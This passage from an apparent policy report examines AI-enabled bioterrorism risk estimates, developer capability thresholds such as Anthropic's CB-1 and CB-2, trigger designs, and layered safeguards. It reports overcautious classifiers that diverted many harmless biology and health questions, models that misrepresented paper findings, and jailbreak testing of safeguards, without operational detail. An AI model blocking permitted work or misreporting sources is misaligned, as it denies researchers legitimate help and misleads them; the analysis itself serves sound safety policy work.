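*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) works through a similar chain with real estimates. It considers one scenario, in which an individual or a group of up to five people, without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, makes a virus and starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. It compares the present with a possible future in which AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to do the laboratory work and helps them write a satisfactory attack plan.

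The table gives Righetti's central figures for the present and, after the arrow, for the AI scenario. The last row multiplies them together.

| | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share able to do the laboratory work | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Share of those who would overcome the other obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
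| Attempts a year per million able people | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Implied attacks per century | 0.6 → 1.2 | 0.16 → 3.4 | 0.05 → 1.0 |

At present, about three quarters of the implied attacks come from the PhDs, who make up less than 0.1% of the people counted. In the AI scenario, their share falls to about a fifth and the graduates become the main source, which is broadly consistent with Sandberg and Nelson's model. The number of people able to make a virus grows elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk grows only sevenfold because most of the newly able people belong to groups less inclined to try.

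Righetti gives each attack a 20% chance of starting an epidemic, which would kill about 2.5 million people. He simulates the uncertainty in every figure and estimates the annual chance of such an epidemic at 0.15% now and 1.05% in the AI scenario. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The large wet-lab trial found no gain close to ten percentage points with mid-2025 models, so the higher figures describe a possible future, not the effect of those models.

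The evidence for the rate of attempts is particularly weak. Righetti assumed that graduates would try twice as often once AI improved their odds, which doubles their contribution to the risk, but nobody has measured whether they would. The assumption matters because his model multiplies the rate of attempts by the chance of success. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the graduates' laboratory success rate rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their rate of attempts rises to one per million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000.

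Six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, reviewed the model and gave their own figures. Their median estimates were somewhat lower than Righetti's, with the annual risk rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. They had read his draft first, which may have pulled their answers towards his. Their uncertainty was greater at later steps in the chain. Their estimates spanned a factor of about 10 for the number of able people, 100 for the chance of an epidemic, and 1,000 for expected deaths.

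### What forecasters expect

Another approach is to ask many people directly for the final probability. The largest survey of this kind, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% when the experts were asked to assume that AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

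The institute asked about countermeasures in a different scenario, where AI enables half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. The median risk in this scenario was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if developers kept the parameters of frontier models private and protected the models against being tricked into ignoring their safeguards (jailbreaking), and if major economies made suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their customers and orders.

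The reduction is 0.85 percentage points a year. An epidemic of the specified size kills at least 100,000 people, so the measures would reduce expected deaths by at least 850 a year (0.0085 × 100,000). The 0.4% and the better-known 1.5% belong to different scenarios, so subtracting one from the other, which would give 1,100 deaths, does not measure this reduction. If an epidemic killed 2.5 million people, as Righetti assumes, the measures would reduce expected deaths by about 21,000 a year.

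The experts who estimated the 1.5% risk treated a high test score as at least as alarming as direct proof that half of non-experts could make a virus, which is odd, since the score is much weaker evidence. Most of them expected AI to reach that score only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025. The experts were guessing what such a score would mean in practice, without the results of the wet-lab trial, so o3's score does not establish that the risk has been 1.5% ever since.

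In its next survey, the institute tested how well forecasters could predict that trial's results. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, 2026). The median respondent expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. In fact, 6.6% of the internet-only group and 5.2% of the AI group completed them.

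Virologists made the largest errors. Their median forecasts of a novice's chance of success were 30% without AI and 40% with it, compared with 8% and 16% from the superforecasters. But the virologists' forecasts imply that AI improves a novice's chances by only a third, which is close to the pooled estimate that Hong and colleagues later drew from all five tasks, while the superforecasters' forecasts imply a doubling. The virologists may have judged reasonably well how much a model helps but underestimated how hard their own work is for beginners, although 17 people are too few to be sure.

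Parry and colleagues also asked respondents to estimate the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, knowing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial most accurately, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

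The respondents then imagined a repeat of the trial in which 25% of the AI group succeeded and only 5% of the internet group did. This fivefold uplift slightly more than doubled their median risk estimate, from 0.3% to 0.7%. The estimate rose less than fivefold partly because novices are only part of the danger. If novices accounted for about a third of the original risk and everything else stayed the same, a fivefold rise in their success would produce this increase. Respondents may also have doubted that success in a trial carries over to a real attempt.

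The survey counts accidental releases as human-caused, so part of the 0.2% or 0.3% comes from accidents that safeguards against misuse would not prevent. The respondents expected little change from newer models, forecasting that the AI group's success rate would be 7% in a 2026 trial and 11% in 2030. They made these forecasts before Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models avoid several of the mistakes that had held novices back.

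### Is the risk too diffuse or too speculative?

The chain shows some places where a government can act on a diffuse risk, meaning one that comes from many people by many routes. Righetti's AI scenario has almost a million able potential attackers around the world, but many of them would use the same few hosted models and order from the same DNA suppliers. A government can regulate those companies without identifying the attackers. Diffuse risk is harder to address when attackers use open-weight models.

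The complaint that the estimates are speculative is harder to answer. In the first round of the 2026 survey, the middle half of the risk forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1% a year, a 200-fold range. The range became much narrower after respondents saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts, but agreement among forecasters doesn't make them right. Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. In October 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* page listed a consensus forecast of 7% for a high-consequence event caused by human bioengineering before 2030. Spread evenly, this is about 1.7% a year, nearly six times the median in either of the institute's surveys, but RAND's question also covers epidemics among animals and plants.

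There is little historical data to check these numbers against. Terrorists have never started an epidemic, and by one count that Righetti cites, biological attacks killed nine people between 1970 and 2019. He had to use loose comparisons to estimate how often people would try. He got about 0.01 attempts a year per million people from past attempts at unconventional weapons, and about 0.1 from plots against US presidents. Public records probably miss many cases. They show about eight US incidents involving the poison ricin this century, or roughly one every three years, but some specialists told Righetti that the true rate is above ten a year.

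The forecasters have also made errors in opposite directions, and these may not cancel out. They expected AI to take years longer than it did to match virologists on a test, which would make the near-term risk look too low. They then greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed with AI, which would make the risk look too high.

AI models now make forecasts of this kind too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that a model matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark in July 2026. Two months later, the institute asked four frontier models to estimate the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. Their estimates ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, compared with 2% from a panel of human experts. A good record on questions with known answers is some reason to take a forecaster seriously, but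 there is no such record for events this rare. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on a workshop of specialists, treats checking such estimates against reality as an unsolved problem for both models and humans.

Engineers can multiply the failure rates of valves and pumps to estimate risk, but this method works less well for terrorism because attackers look for ways around safety systems. The US Department of Homeland Security built its 2006 bioterrorism assessment on event trees, which multiply probabilities along branching sequences of events. The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* concluded that event trees alone were insufficient for modelling terrorism. Anterola and colleagues had a similar difficulty with AI. They could construct an illustrative harm calculation for cyberattacks, but found the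 evidence on biology too sparse to support any numerical limit.

Policymakers in other fields nevertheless act on rare, severe risks with little data. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the nuclear power industry relies on structured expert judgement where the link between causes and accidents is too complex to calculate. A 2004 US presidential directive, quoted by the National Academies, called for regular assessments to guide biodefence spending, although the country had only a handful of attacks to learn from. Waiting for better data is also a decision, and the missing data on epidemics would have to come from an actual epidemic.

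This reply justifies some action, but it doesn't establish how much. Righetti argues for targeted safeguards and compares them to seat belts, which made driving safer without banning cars. The comparison is a little generous, because regulators could learn from many crashes whether seat belts worked. A government with weaker evidence has more reason to prefer measures that would do little harm if its judgment proved wrong.

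### Which decisions depend on the estimate

Whether a safeguard is worth its cost can depend on the risk estimate. Righetti values a life saved at about $8.75 million, following a US government figure. At that value, a safeguard that costs society $100 million a year breaks even if it avoids about 11 expected deaths a year, which means cutting the annual chance of an epidemic with 100,000 deaths by about 0.011 percentage points. If the total annual risk of such an epidemic is 0.2%, the safeguard has to remove about 6% of that risk. At 0.005%, the 25th percentile of forecasts, it wouldn't break even because removing the risk entirely would avoid only five expected deaths a year.

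A safeguard costing $10 billion a year would need to cut the risk by about 1.1 percentage points to justify its cost. This is more than the 0.85 points that the experts credited to safeguards and screening together, in a scenario much worse than anything the trials have found. But if the epidemic killed 2.5 million people, a cut of about 0.05 points would be enough. Changing either the probability or the assumed death toll can therefore reverse the decision on an expensive measure, such as barring legitimate researchers from useful models, delaying a major release, or moving large sums from natural pandemics to deliberate ones. A legal trigger set at a level of expected harm would depend on the same uncertain estimates.

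Other choices depend much less on the total risk estimate. Halving one term in the chain halves the risk along that route, whether the risk starts at 0.01% or 1%. A government can therefore compare two places to intervene by asking what share of attempts each intervention would stop, what it would cost, and how easily an attacker could get around it. Cheap safeguards at a step that most attackers must pass compare well across most of the range of forecasts. The case for measures that also help against natural outbreaks depends even less on the estimate.

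The disagreement between estimates is also a reason to fund better evidence. Repeated trials would improve the estimate of an attempt's chance of success, but the rate of attempts may be more uncertain, and no laboratory can measure it. Righetti thinks government agencies have more scope to reduce that uncertainty, since they can see foiled and abandoned plots that never become public. Developers also hold relevant records, including those of the five suspicious cases at Anthropic that Kaelber describes. If developers reported such cases in a common format, along with the number of users they monitor, analysts could at least follow the trend in suspicious requests, although a suspicious request is not yet an attempt.

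## How to set the point at which a model triggers action

Estimates of expected harm are too uncertain to serve as a legal trigger. Developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, acting when a model reaches a stated level of ability. The Frontier Model Forum considers ability easier to measure than risk.

A complete threshold specifies which people the model helps, the task they get better at, the baseline for comparison, the evidence that counts, and the action that follows. If any of these is missing, somebody has to supply it later, usually after the model is finished but before it is released.

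### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons: CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. The company reworded CB-2 between April and June 2026.

| Threshold | Whose ability | What help counts | What harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Significant help to make or obtain known weapons and deploy them | Serious potential for catastrophic damage |
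| CB-2, April 2026 | Threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | Significant help to do the same with novel weapons | Damage far beyond past catastrophes such as COVID-19 |
| CB-2, June 2026 | Well-resourced teams | Replacing a world-leading specialist whom the team would otherwise have to recruit | Potential for catastrophic harm |

In April, Anthropic explained in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview that, on a very literal reading of the earlier wording, that model and many others already gave such teams "significant help" because they made the teams more productive in general. The company had meant a much larger change, like having a world-leading expert constantly available, and said it would probably revise the text. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, Anthropic describes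 the new wording as a clarification, not a substantive change.

But the reworded threshold covers a wider range of harm, because it drops the comparison with COVID-19, and a narrower kind of help. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it covers only models replacing scarce experts and leaves out other ways a model could contribute.

The June findings partly support his objection. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel weapons and materially improve their chances of success. That sounds like "significant help" under the April wording, but it isn't enough under the June wording. Modest help could also add the most risk when it goes to such teams. But a threshold that every capable model crosses doesn't help anyone decide when to act, so Anthropic had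 good reason to change it.

The meaning of "catastrophic" also differs between Anthropic's documents. In the Responsible Scaling Policy, it refers to the most severe outcomes, such as threats to humanity's existence. Anthropic applies the same two thresholds in a separate framework for legal compliance, where catastrophic risk includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. An attack could therefore count as catastrophic under the compliance framework but be far less severe than the outcomes the Responsible Scaling Policy describes.

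Other developers draw similar lines. The Frontier Model Forum finds that most published frameworks use slight variations of the same criterion, which is whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources. OpenAI has two levels, which *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds* summarised in 2025. A model is "High" if it can substantially assist novices in creating or obtaining dangerous weapons, and "Critical" if it can substantially assist experts in developing new threats, such as agents capable of causing a pandemic. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework used a single level for this kind of misuse, based on whether helping people with low or medium resources would add expected harm on a severe scale. That makes it partly a risk threshold,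 so applying it requires a difficult estimate of how many people would try to cause such harm.

The upper levels differ more than their names suggest. OpenAI's 2025 wording for "Critical" resembles the version of CB-2 that Anthropic abandoned, because it counts help to experts even if the model can't replace one. A model like Mythos 5, which probably accelerates expert teams, could plausibly be "Critical" by that wording and still fall below the current CB-2. A law requiring developers to act on their own highest threshold would treat such a model differently depending on who built it.

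### The judgements of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic changed its policy to put more weight on an overall assessment of risk, though it must still say whether a model has crossed a threshold. Previously, it had to decide whether each model required the protections attached to a given safety level, so it sorted its tests by whether they could show that a model had crossed a threshold or show that it had not.

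In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model whose system card followed the new policy. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2, because experts found it weak at open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and telling good hypotheses from bad. Anthropic also acknowledged that the model had reached the top of many of the company's most objective tests. The company increasingly had to rely on reports from users and experts, which it called inherently subjective.

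In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was near CB-2 but had not crossed it, and described this conclusion as far less clear than for earlier models. The strongest evidence for a crossing was the crop disease exercise, in which most of the generalist teams outscored the specialists. The model also did well on an unpublished prediction task involving harmless viral shells used in gene therapy, even when given misleading data that had caused earlier models to do poorly. Several experts said it had done work they would otherwise have sought from a specialist consultant.

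The weaknesses that counted most on the other side were that the model rarely came up with ideas reviewers considered new and that it showed poor strategic judgement, sometimes carrying out a plan after detecting its flaws. Anthropic added that AI tends to perform worse in real work than on well-specified tests, and that getting the best science out of a model still takes considerable expertise. Anthropic could not test the model's designs in a laboratory, so the model could be more or less capable than the assessment suggests.

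Anthropic nevertheless added safeguards because it thought the model might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. It released the model to the public as Claude Fable 5, in which requests for frontier biology research are redirected to a weaker model, and offered Mythos 5's biological capabilities only to vetted users. With these measures, it rated the remaining risk from novel weapons as low, but higher than for any previous model and very uncertain. It also warned that a determined and well-resourced state might have a significant chance of accessing the model without its safeguards, for example by stealing its parameters.

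The September decision on Mythos 5.1 followed the same pattern. The model exceeded several scores that Anthropic had set in advance as notable, including the 75th percentile of 57 skilled human participants on an RNA sequence design task. Anthropic regards such tests as necessary but not sufficient, and gave more weight to its experts, none of whom has yet rated any of its models as equal to a world-leading specialist. The experts reported the same weaknesses as before, and also that the model sometimes misrepresented the findings of real papers and that it produced plans that ignored stated limits on space and staff. Some of these faults may have been worse in the tested version, which had its safeguards removed, and Anthropic said this modestly reduced its confidence. It kept the wider protections introduced with Mythos 5, which it had not applied to the weaker Claude Opus 5. Anthropic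 treated Claude Opus 5.5, whose system card also dates from September, as having reached CB-1.

By November the question had become how anyone would recognise that a model had crossed the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results for Claude Mythos 5.2, which again fell short of CB-2 in Anthropic's judgement. In an exercise on viruses that infect bacteria, no team's report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that the work done with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for the work done with Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's judgement but wants to know what higher numbers would have changed it. He also doubts that this method would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it mattered.

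The working-day figures can't be used to answer his question. In June, graders of the crop disease exercise estimated an average of 72.5 days for work done with Mythos 5, nearly five times the November figure for a later and stronger model. The tasks were different, so the drop doesn't show how the models compare. Such a figure could serve as a trigger only if the exercise and the marking stayed the same from one release to the next.

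### An outside review of the September decision

Independent reviewers who examined the published evidence on Mythos 5.1 agreed that the model probably falls short of CB-2. They were less satisfied with how Anthropic reached that conclusion, because it relied heavily on a few experts, perhaps fewer than ten, including the three chemists who had disagreed widely.

The reviewers also suspected that the RNA design task understated the model's ability. Human participants had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of computer use and a text allowance worth about $50. The reviewers estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. Anthropic's own results give this suspicion some support. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure when Anthropic gave it a 24-hour budget, twice the text allowance and reports from earlier attempts. The reports may explain part of the gain,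 but a test meant to find a model's limits should at least show that more time and computing would not have raised the score.

Their most serious complaint was that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological risk before release, although it had let outsiders test the model for other dangers. Independent specialists did grade some of the exercises, but that is a much smaller job than checking the whole argument, which now rests on judgements that a reader of the system card can't reproduce.

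### Three designs and how they fail

A developer with a fixed line acts only once the evidence shows that a model has crossed it. The main attraction of this rule is that outsiders can see it and plan around it. But the evidence is never complete, because no one can ethically test the whole path to a weapon. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that this makes even a perfectly honest developer lean towards concluding that a model hasn't crossed the line. One missing or doubtful step is enough for that conclusion, while concluding that the model has crossed it requires evidence covering nearly every step.

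When a fixed threshold fails, developers' practice starts to differ from the rule. They add safeguards to models that officially haven't reached the threshold, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, or change the threshold when models reach it, as happened with CB-2. Each step can be reasonable in itself, but outsiders can no longer predict from the threshold what a developer will do.

Under a precautionary trigger, safeguards apply unless the developer can rule out the dangerous capability. Anthropic used one in May 2025 for Claude Opus 4. According to the *System card* for that model, the company could not rule out that it gave novices dangerous help, so it released the model with the stronger protections. Anthropic has since treated its frontier models as CB-1 by default. A precautionary trigger suits a field in which conclusive evidence may never arrive, because the developer does not have to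 prove danger before acting.

Once one model has failed the test, hardly any later model can be ruled out. The trigger then stops distinguishing between models, and the burden falls on people with legitimate questions. The usual signs are complaints from blocked users and safeguards that the developer soon has to loosen. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Many of the diverted requests had been everyday questions about health and education. Anthropic evidently decided that most of the diversions had been unnecessary.

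Since February, Anthropic has emphasised a graded judgement of overall risk, which takes account of safeguards and likely attackers as well as capability. This is closer to what a policymaker wants to know, but the judgement can drift gradually. The company called the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible" for Mythos Preview in April, and "low but still not negligible" for Mythos 5 in June. Part of the difference may reflect the later model's wider release, since Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. But the policy does not specify which of its risk ratings should stop a release.

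An overall judgement can also be wrong because a safeguard it relies on isn't working. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report. The filters Anthropic introduced with its stronger protections in May 2025 did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026. The threshold had triggered the right action, but nobody noticed for eleven months that it was incomplete. A threshold therefore needs a check that the safeguards it triggers are working.

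### Warning levels below the line

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes keeping thresholds such as CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and adding levels between them. Each level would depend on something a developer can measure, such as how long people take to finish a task in an uplift trial, or how much an expert has to correct. The developer would commit in advance to strengthening protection at a given result. Partial evidence would count in favour of acting, and the developer would have to justify doing nothing. The proposal leaves specialists to define the levels. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for developers whose models are behind the leaders, already includes "pre-hazard" thresholds and an early warning protocol.

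Much of what is needed to set a trigger point already exists. Anthropic announces beforehand which test results it will treat as notable, but it does not commit to doing anything when one occurs. Adding that commitment would take little extra work.

Noise in the test results is a bigger obstacle than the proposal allows for. In the crop disease exercise, which had only five or six teams each time, generalists did better in June and specialists did slightly better in September. A rule tied to that comparison would have switched protections on for Mythos 5 and off again for Mythos 5.1, which was at least as capable overall. A sensible rule would require repeated results, or stronger evidence to lift a safeguard than to impose one. The trigger also has to be based on help with a difficult step, since help with an easy one hardly changes the risk.

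### Decisions without an agreed trigger

A cyber case from June 2026 shows what can happen when a government has no threshold of its own. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page for the system card, dates the suspension of both models to 12 June, three days after the card was published, and attributes it to a US export-control directive. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, officials feared that users could get past Fable 5's safeguards and use its ability to attack computer systems. They raised this in informal conversations, and the Commerce Department then reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from the model. Anthropic withdrew it worldwide. The department later lifted the restrictions but kept the right to reimpose them.

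Anthropic had published results from its own attempts to break the safeguards, from a public bounty programme and from the UK AI Security Institute, and had concluded that breaking them was extremely difficult though not impossible. But nobody had settled how difficult it needed to be, so it is hard to say whether the officials overreacted or Anthropic released the model too early.

SecureBio expects a similar scramble over biology to go worse. A cyber capability works as soon as someone runs the code, so officials can observe it fairly directly. Biological harm also requires materials and laboratory work, so the danger is likely to grow gradually as models provide more uplift, with no obvious point at which it begins. Officials would have less evidence and might have just as little time. Suddenly withdrawing the model would also take it away from researchers working on vaccines and diagnostics.

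Raj Panjabi recommends agreeing on the trigger and the response beforehand. In 2023, while he was at the White House, he learned that H5N1 influenza had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. His team had already decided to treat sustained transmission between people as the sign of an emergency. Local hospital data showed no unusual rise in cases, so he advised against alerting the president.

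In October 2026 Panjabi proposed three triggers for action on AI, each with its own response. The first is evidence that someone without advanced expertise has used AI to solve experimental problems that previously needed an expert's judgement. The response is independent testing of models before release. The second is an order for a dangerous AI-generated sequence, placed with a DNA supplier or run through an automated laboratory. The response is tools for marking and tracing the output of biological design software. The third is proof that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires. The response is wider screening by DNA suppliers, remotely operated laboratories and makers of benchtop synthesisers, which produce DNA in the user's own laboratory.

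These are better triggers than a model's answer to an alarming question because they concern the step from information to physical work. But they are incomplete as rules, since Panjabi does not say how much of a reduction is substantial or who would certify the proof. The first two responses, testing and tracing, are also partly how their own triggers would be detected. Without independent tests, officials might never learn that a novice had solved an expert's problem, and without tracing, a supplier might not know that AI had designed a sequence. Both would have to be in place beforehand, just as the Cambodian hospitals were already collecting data when the alert came. Stronger restrictions would then be the action taken after a trigger.

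### Who should test and who should decide

At Anthropic, specialists write up the evidence, colleagues comment on it, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision. The same company writes the threshold, runs most of the tests, judges the results and sells the model. It has often been cautious. *After Mythos*, by the US advocacy group ARI, commends Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview but argues that policymakers can't assume other developers will do the same. ARI suggests borrowing the safety case from aviation and energy regulation. A safety case is a written argument that sets out the developer's claim, the evidence for it and the assumptions that remain uncertain, so outsiders could at least see which judgement to dispute.

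SecureBio wants independent evaluators to have real access to models. Some developers now grant access, but they often decide what the testers may examine and have no duty to act on the findings. SecureBio suggests requiring independent biological tests for every model that the US government buys or uses, and giving some protection from lawsuits to developers that submit their models and address the risks found. The purchasing rule is easy to enforce but misses companies that don't sell to the government, so the legal protection would have to attract them. That protection should depend on fixing the problems, as SecureBio proposes. Otherwise, a developer could commission an undemanding test and use it as a defense against lawsuits. A 2026 Virginia law instructs a state commission to study a related idea, voluntary certification by independent expert bodies.

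Tests also need to be standardized. SecureBio argues that two models' scores are comparable only if evaluators run the same test with the same settings. Its BioTIER test checks whether a model refuses dangerous requests, including disguised ones, while still answering harmless ones. SecureBio builds such tests and would gain from a requirement to use them, but its argument is sound, as the working-day estimates show.

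A standard would have to specify whether models are tested with their safeguards on. On SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index, which combines several benchmarks, some newer models score below older ones from the same family because they refuse more questions. Testing with safeguards on shows roughly what an ordinary user can get, while testing without them shows what someone could get by stealing the model or breaking its protections. A regulator needs both results, and the second requires the developer's cooperation. Standard tests would still have the usual limits of benchmarks, so they are most useful for deciding which models need a slower and more expensive trial.

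SecureBio leaves policymakers to decide who declares that a model has crossed a threshold. Evaluators can report what a model does and how sure they are, but they have no special authority on how much risk the public should accept. Developers need to be able to restrict their own models immediately, because they see the evidence first. Letting them decide whether to release a model near the threshold is harder to justify, because most of the harm from a mistake would fall on other people. Panjabi notes that the voluntary White House Accord on Superintelligence, which several leading AI companies signed in October 2026, largely leaves that decision to developers.

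A statute can fix who decides, what evidence developers must hand over, how long officials have to respond and which restrictions they may impose. It can leave technical levels, such as test scores, to an agency that revises them on a published schedule. This addresses the best objection to a government threshold, which is that it would go out of date. Anthropic had to rewrite CB-2 within months, and a legislature would have taken longer. Revising the levels between releases would also make it harder to tailor a threshold to a particular model.

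## How far developers' own safeguards go, and what law adds

A threshold protects people only if the safeguards it triggers work. The developer of a hosted model supplies those safeguards and is well placed to do so, because every request and answer passes through servers that it or a cloud partner controls.

### From request to response

Developers start building safeguards into a model before anyone uses it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) describes how they filter hazardous material, such as detailed protocols for engineering pathogens, out of the training data. They also use refusal training, in which people or other AI systems rate the model's answers and the developer adjusts the model until it declines dangerous requests. Filtering is incomplete because much of the knowledge that would help an attacker also helps with vaccines,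 and a model can sometimes infer what was removed from what remains. Refusal training leaves the model's knowledge in place, so a user who gets past the refusal can still reach it.

Developers add classifiers, smaller AI systems that check the main model's inputs and outputs. For its biology classifier, Anthropic writes a "constitution", a set of rules that separate permitted from restricted content. It turns these rules into examples that train the classifier to recognise both restricted requests and harmful answers. When the classifier flags either one, the system withholds the answer or passes the request to a weaker model.

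A classifier that looks at one exchange at a time can miss a project in which no single question is alarming. Account monitoring looks for patterns in a user's behaviour over a longer period, which requires storing conversations. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company keeps data from its Mythos models for 30 days by default. It is also preparing a version in which automated monitoring runs on data that stays in the customer's own systems, which could matter a lot to a drug company with unpublished molecules to protect.

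Managed access loosens the safeguards for users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers each institution's biosafety and security controls and its intended use of the model. Approved users get more detailed answers on dual-use topics, though some blocks remain. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims.

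All of these layers fail if someone copies the model's parameters and runs them elsewhere. Developers restrict which staff and machines can reach the parameters and require a second person to approve sensitive actions. They can also limit how fast data leaves the servers, which makes theft slower and easier to notice because the files are very large. Anthropic adopted such controls in May 2025, mainly against sophisticated non-state attackers, who are easier to stop than states.

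### Fable and Mythos

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable, the general release, has extra classifiers for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and Anthropic lifts some of these restrictions for Mythos's vetted users. If a biology request triggers a classifier in one of Anthropic's apps, the request goes to the newest Claude Opus model and the app tells the user. By default, software that calls Fable directly does not switch to another model automatically, according to Anthropic's system card.

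Anthropic launched Fable with almost all biology requests blocked. It expected many harmless questions to trigger the classifier, but accepted this because the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported that the launch drew a backlash from AI researchers. In August, a retrained classifier cut diversions by 85% and let clinicians get more help. Anthropic conceded that professional biologists and drug developers could not yet use Fable for their work, because it still diverted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design.

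The line between harmful and useful work is hard to draw because the two can look alike. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research that isolated toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are very likely harmless but close to dangerous ones, and the August update narrowed this safety margin.

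The 85% figure measures the drop in fallbacks, not the classifier's error rate. If nearly every biology request fell back at launch and people have kept asking the same things, roughly one in seven still does. Some of these are dual-use requests that Anthropic means to divert and some are mistakes, but the company has not published the proportions, or how many harmful requests the new classifier misses. It reports only that the classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research.

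A classifier's rates of missing harmful requests and blocking harmless ones both matter. Suppose, using invented numbers, that users send a million biology requests a day and ten of them belong to an attempt to cause harm. A classifier that catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others will block about 10,000 harmless requests and nine or ten harmful ones. About 99.9% of its blocks are mistakes, so a block on its own is almost no evidence of a user's intentions. Now suppose the developer loosens the classifier so that it wrongly blocks only 0.15% of harmless requests. Total blocks fall by about 85%. If the catch rate stays at 95%, users face fewer mistaken blocks and no more harmful requests get through. If the catch rate drops to 80%, the number of harmful requests that get through quadruples, from one every two days to two a day. An announcement that reported only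 the fall in blocks would not show which of these had happened.

The safeguards seem to hinder scientists outside biology only slightly. On a test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic reports scores of 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, and attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. The safeguards mainly hinder biologists. On a protein design test, Anthropic reports a score of 85.1% for Mythos 5.2 and none for Fable 5.2.

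The older Claude Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% on the same protein test with its safeguards off. If Fable 5.2 still sends biology requests to the newest Opus model, as Fable 5 did, the model answering them is nearly as good at this task. Fallback then gives less protection, and most of the protection has to come from the classifiers on Opus itself.

Legitimate biologists waited months for access to Anthropic's Mythos models. In June, Mythos 5 was open only to partners who defend critical software. In August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offered cheaper access to research groups whose lead scientist had passed a verification check, but limited biology and chemistry groups to Opus models. By November, life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2 through a Life Sciences Verification Program, which also offers Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards.

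One weakness of vetting is that it admits people with training and laboratories, whom a model could help most if they meant harm. The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters came from a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, who would presumably have passed a check of his employer and field. Managed access therefore requires monitoring users after they are approved. It still makes misuse riskier for users, because the developer knows who they are.

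### How well the safeguards work

Few public figures show how well safeguards work, and most come from developers. The best known are in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), in which Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested an early version of these classifiers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across 10,000 machine-written attempts to get past the model's protections, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by about 24%.

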